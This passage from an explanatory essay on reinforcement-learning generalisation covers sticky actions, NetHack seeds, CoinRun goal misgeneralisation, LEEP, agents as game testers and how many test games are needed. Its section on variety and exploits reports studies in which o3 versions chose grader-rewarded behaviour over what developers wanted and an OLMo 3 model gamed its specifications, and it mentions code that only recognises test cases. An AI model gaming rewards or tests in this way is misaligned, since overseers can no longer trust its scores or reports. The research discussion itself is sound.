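|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute went from about twice DQN's score in Asterix and Space Invaders to a fifth of it or less. Both programs also trained with sticky actions, so the table shows which method can learn without a fixed script, not how an agent copes with randomness it never met in training. An older comparison by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, addresses that more directly. Agents that had memorised their games did much worse once the game became slightly random. Agents trained with some randomness held up better but scored lower when there was none.

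Machado and colleagues also considered making the agent wait for a random time at the start of each game. They objected that the rest of the game would stay predictable, so an agent could still exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and gave Q\*bert as an example. The agent that scored almost a million points in Q\*bert in 2018 played with such a random wait, though it may have used a different bug from the one they had in mind.

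Sticky actions would probably have made that exploit much rarer. If a trick requires ten changes of action at exact moments, and each has a 75% chance of happening on time, the whole sequence works in about 6% of attempts ($0.75^{10}$). Sticky actions do little against an exploit that still works when some actions are late. The CoastRunners boat could steer back after a turn that lasted too long, and a soldier in StarCraft II that fires slightly late still wears down the enemy's shield.

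*Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, reports that the randomness added by sticky actions usually lowers scores, although the better of its two algorithms still scored higher than the other. The framework turns sticky actions on by default.

### More dungeons

Changing the seed changes the level itself, whereas sticky actions change how the game responds. Küttler and colleagues trained NetHack agents on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 others. Agents trained on only a few seeds did well on those but poorly on new ones. Agents trained on more seeds did better in the test, both at scoring points and at finding the staircase. With at least 1,000 training seeds, the gap between training and test performance became narrow, and Küttler and colleagues conclude that the agents could no longer rely on memorisation.

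The experiment is good evidence that varying a condition during training helps an agent handle changes in that condition. But the seed doesn't affect the date, so an agent could train on a million seeds in one week without encountering a full moon.

Some situations also remain rare no matter how many seeds are used. Küttler and colleagues' main experiments used a new seed for every game, yet chameleons became a more common cause of death as the agents improved and went deeper into the dungeon. A chameleon in NetHack keeps turning into other random creatures, so it can appear as a monster the agent has hardly ever seen. The researchers suggest that the agents hadn't yet learned what the symbols for such rare monsters meant.

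### Moving the coin

The levels of a game can vary a great deal without varying in the way that matters, as happened with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The player starts at the left end of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin worth 10 points, the only points available. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere.

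The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels had many different layouts, but in all of them going right earned exactly as much as getting the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so more often reduced it further. This is striking because an agent that ignores the coin loses very little in such training. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a program that moved right and jumped at random got a moved coin in about 55.5% of levels. If the rate was similar in Langosco and colleagues' levels, an agent that always ran to the end would have missed the coin in about 44.5% of the levels where it was randomly placed, or fewer than one in 100 of all training levels.

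The same measurement shows that a success rate can overstate how much of the goal an agent has learned. The ordinary trained agent in the 2023 experiment got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but this was less than 4 percentage points better than the program that moved right at random, and it may owe even that advantage to avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, an agent that can't see the coin. Even their agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than this baseline, so they didn't ignore it completely.

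Training doesn't have to include every position that will come up later. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each training level. Their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

Neither 2% of levels nor a fifth of the range is a general rule. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with a mouse in a maze, where the cheese was always within a region around the top-right corner. Enlarging the region helped, but the mouse still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

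It is also hard to predict which wrong cue an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of cases, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. When the agents later had to choose between unfamiliar objects, shape generally mattered more than colour.

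Brown and Young mainly studied what happens when an agent trains on one goal and then another. They trained 96 agents on two goals in turn, for 3 million steps each, and then let every agent choose between pairs of objects. The agents still valued features of the first goal, even when those features had no part in the second. If both goals were crosses, for example, an agent valued crosses more strongly and learned less about the new colour. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably.

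This suggests that moving the coin from the start is better than adding a few corrected levels after an agent has learned to run right. This is an inference, because Brown and Young replaced one goal with another and didn't test adding corrected levels. Their mazes are also far simpler than most games.

### Acting as if the rules might be different

Adding variety requires the designer to supply whatever is missing. Ghosh and colleagues instead ask what an agent should do in a situation its training didn't prepare it for.

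In one example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps perfectly. The map then works every time, so training teaches the robot to rely on it. But the robot may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

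The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot has trained on too few maps to read every new one correctly, so the location is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this happens whenever an agent learns from a limited set of contexts, even if the screen shows everything.

After training, many different games are still consistent with what the agent has seen. Write $P(M\mid D)$ for the probability that game $M$ is the real one, given the training data $D$. The agent should then maximise its average return over all of these possible games:

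$$J(\pi)=\sum_{M} P(M\mid D)\,V(\pi;M).$$

Ordinary training maximises return in the training games alone and ignores uncertainty about other games. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest $J$ also has the highest expected return in use, as long as the agent's initial probabilities were right.

In a small experiment, an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. On the training pictures, DQN learned to give the right answer at once. On new pictures, if its first guess was wrong, it kept repeating that guess, because it had not learned in training what to do after a mistake. Two variants with the same training score did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried the remaining categories in order of confidence.

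Suppose the first guess is right for 80% of new pictures and the game stops after 20 guesses. An agent that keeps repeating its first guess loses 20 points on each of the other pictures, or 4 points per picture on average. With ten categories, an agent that never repeats a guess makes at most nine mistakes per picture, so it loses at most 1.8 points on average.

The CoinRun agent could use the same approach. If it reaches the right-hand wall and the level doesn't end, the coin must be somewhere else, and the agent should turn back. Langosco and colleagues' agents couldn't do this because their networks had no memory of earlier steps, including where they had already been.

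Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called LEEP, which trains several policies together to approximate the best behaviour under uncertainty. It did significantly better than existing methods on several Procgen games.

The approach works best when mistakes are obvious and do little harm. In the guessing game, the agent learns of every wrong answer, but a NetHack agent playing at full moon gets no sign that its choices have become worse, and one of them may kill the hero. The average also covers only the games that the agent's starting assumptions allow, so an agent that gives no weight to games whose rules depend on the date won't prepare for one.

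Varied training has the same limitation. Researchers varied the seed, the timing of actions and the position of the coin because they already suspected that these mattered. A partial solution is to list everything a game reads from outside itself, such as the clock, and vary all of it without knowing what each item does. That would have covered the full moon but not the rings in Go, which come from the players' moves.

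### Could variety make exploits more likely?

More varied training might also have the side effect of encouraging models to work out what earns reward and do that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait of a model more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Working out what earns reward is one such strategy.

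Training in more environments may favor strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one. Suppose, for illustration, that a budget covers 10,000 training games. If they are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 1,000 games. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in only 10. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 games either way, so its advantage over the tricks grows with the number of environments. The same reasoning applies to general habits, such as checking whether a plan is working.

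*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can win even when it is very rare at the start, if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) reserves the first term for models that actively reason about what will earn reward. The spinning CoastRunners boat exploited its reward without any concept of what a reward is. A language model could seek reward without hacking it if it considered writing code that only recognises the test cases, decided that a grader would probably catch it, and solved the problem properly.

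If the prediction is right, varied training could make agents fail less often in new conditions but exploit flaws in the scoring more. Where the scoring is sound, misbehaving would not raise a reward-seeking model's score.

Apollo Research reports checking the framework on several training set-ups and models. This supports its account of how traits spread, but doesn't by itself test the claim about variety. Such a test would compare two training runs that use the same amount of compute, one with a few environments and one with many, and measure reward-seeking after each.

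The closest experiments vary the amount of reinforcement learning instead. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

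Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, however, found that an OLMo 3 model gamed its specifications more often after further training. If the two studies used comparable versions, this would be a case of more exploitation without more reward-seeking, as with the boat, and a test of the prediction would have to measure both.

### Agents as game testers

The patch to the StarCraft II reward, the ring positions in KataGo's training and the prohibitions in prompts all dealt with known exploits. Searching for exploits before anyone relies on the system could find them earlier, and the agents that learn to use such exploits are well suited to the search.

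Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) describe using learning agents to test games at the game company Electronic Arts in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Game developers often test levels with scripted characters that follow a navigation mesh, a prepared map of where characters can walk. These characters never try to walk through a wall, because the map doesn't include that route. A learning agent doesn't start with the assumption that walls are solid, so it may try to walk through them.

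The researchers built a small test level and left one wall without collision detection, so that a player could walk through it. Their agents could move, turn and jump as if with a game controller. The agents earned reward for getting closer to a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. A scripted character took the long way round, but the learning agent soon discovered that it could walk through the wall and learned to use it as a shortcut.

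In a second version of the level, the researchers added five places where a player would get stuck. They recorded where each agent was when its time ran out, and all five places showed up clearly on the resulting map. The system carried out about 30,000 actions a second, which the researchers estimate is equivalent to 3,000 human players.

Early in training, the agents spread fairly evenly over the level, but by the end they kept close to the best route. A tester who looks only at the finished agent will therefore see the exploit that earns the most reward but may miss faults elsewhere, so the records from early training are worth keeping.

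These were easy conditions, because the researchers had planted the faults and knew what to look for. The gap in the wall also lay on a shortcut to the goal, so the reward led the agents to it. A similar gap that led nowhere useful would not have changed the trained agent's route. Somebody still has to recognise a fault when an agent finds it, which is harder if the only sign is a good score.

The adversaries that researchers later trained against KataGo were a harder test of the same idea, since nobody had planted the weaknesses they found. That search succeeded but took far more computing than the repairs did. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. In NetHack's Oracle task, for example, a faulty check went unreported for years because no agent was good enough to trigger it.

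### How many test games are enough?

A tester with no idea what to look for can simply run many games and examine the bad ones. If a condition occurs in a share $p$ of games, independently each time, the chance that $n$ test games all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a condition occurs in 1 game in 1,000, the probability that it never appears in 500 random test games is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. With the 1,000 games that Küttler and colleagues ask for, the probability is 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 games.

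Testers may not notice the condition even when it comes up during testing. If it comes up once in 500 games and the agent scores nothing in that game, the average score falls by only about 0.2%. Testers therefore need to look at the worst games one by one, and even then a single bad game may look like bad luck.

The formula also assumes that each game is an independent draw, but games run on the same day share a date. If a laboratory runs all its games on one randomly chosen day, it has a seven in eight chance of missing NetHack's full moon, however many it runs. Spreading the games over 20 randomly chosen days would reduce that chance to about 7%.

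Friday the 13th is harder to catch because it occurs only about once every 212 days. A test spread over 30 random days would miss it 87% of the time. A tester who knows about the rule can set the clock to Friday, 13 November 2026, and check the agent in a single batch of games.
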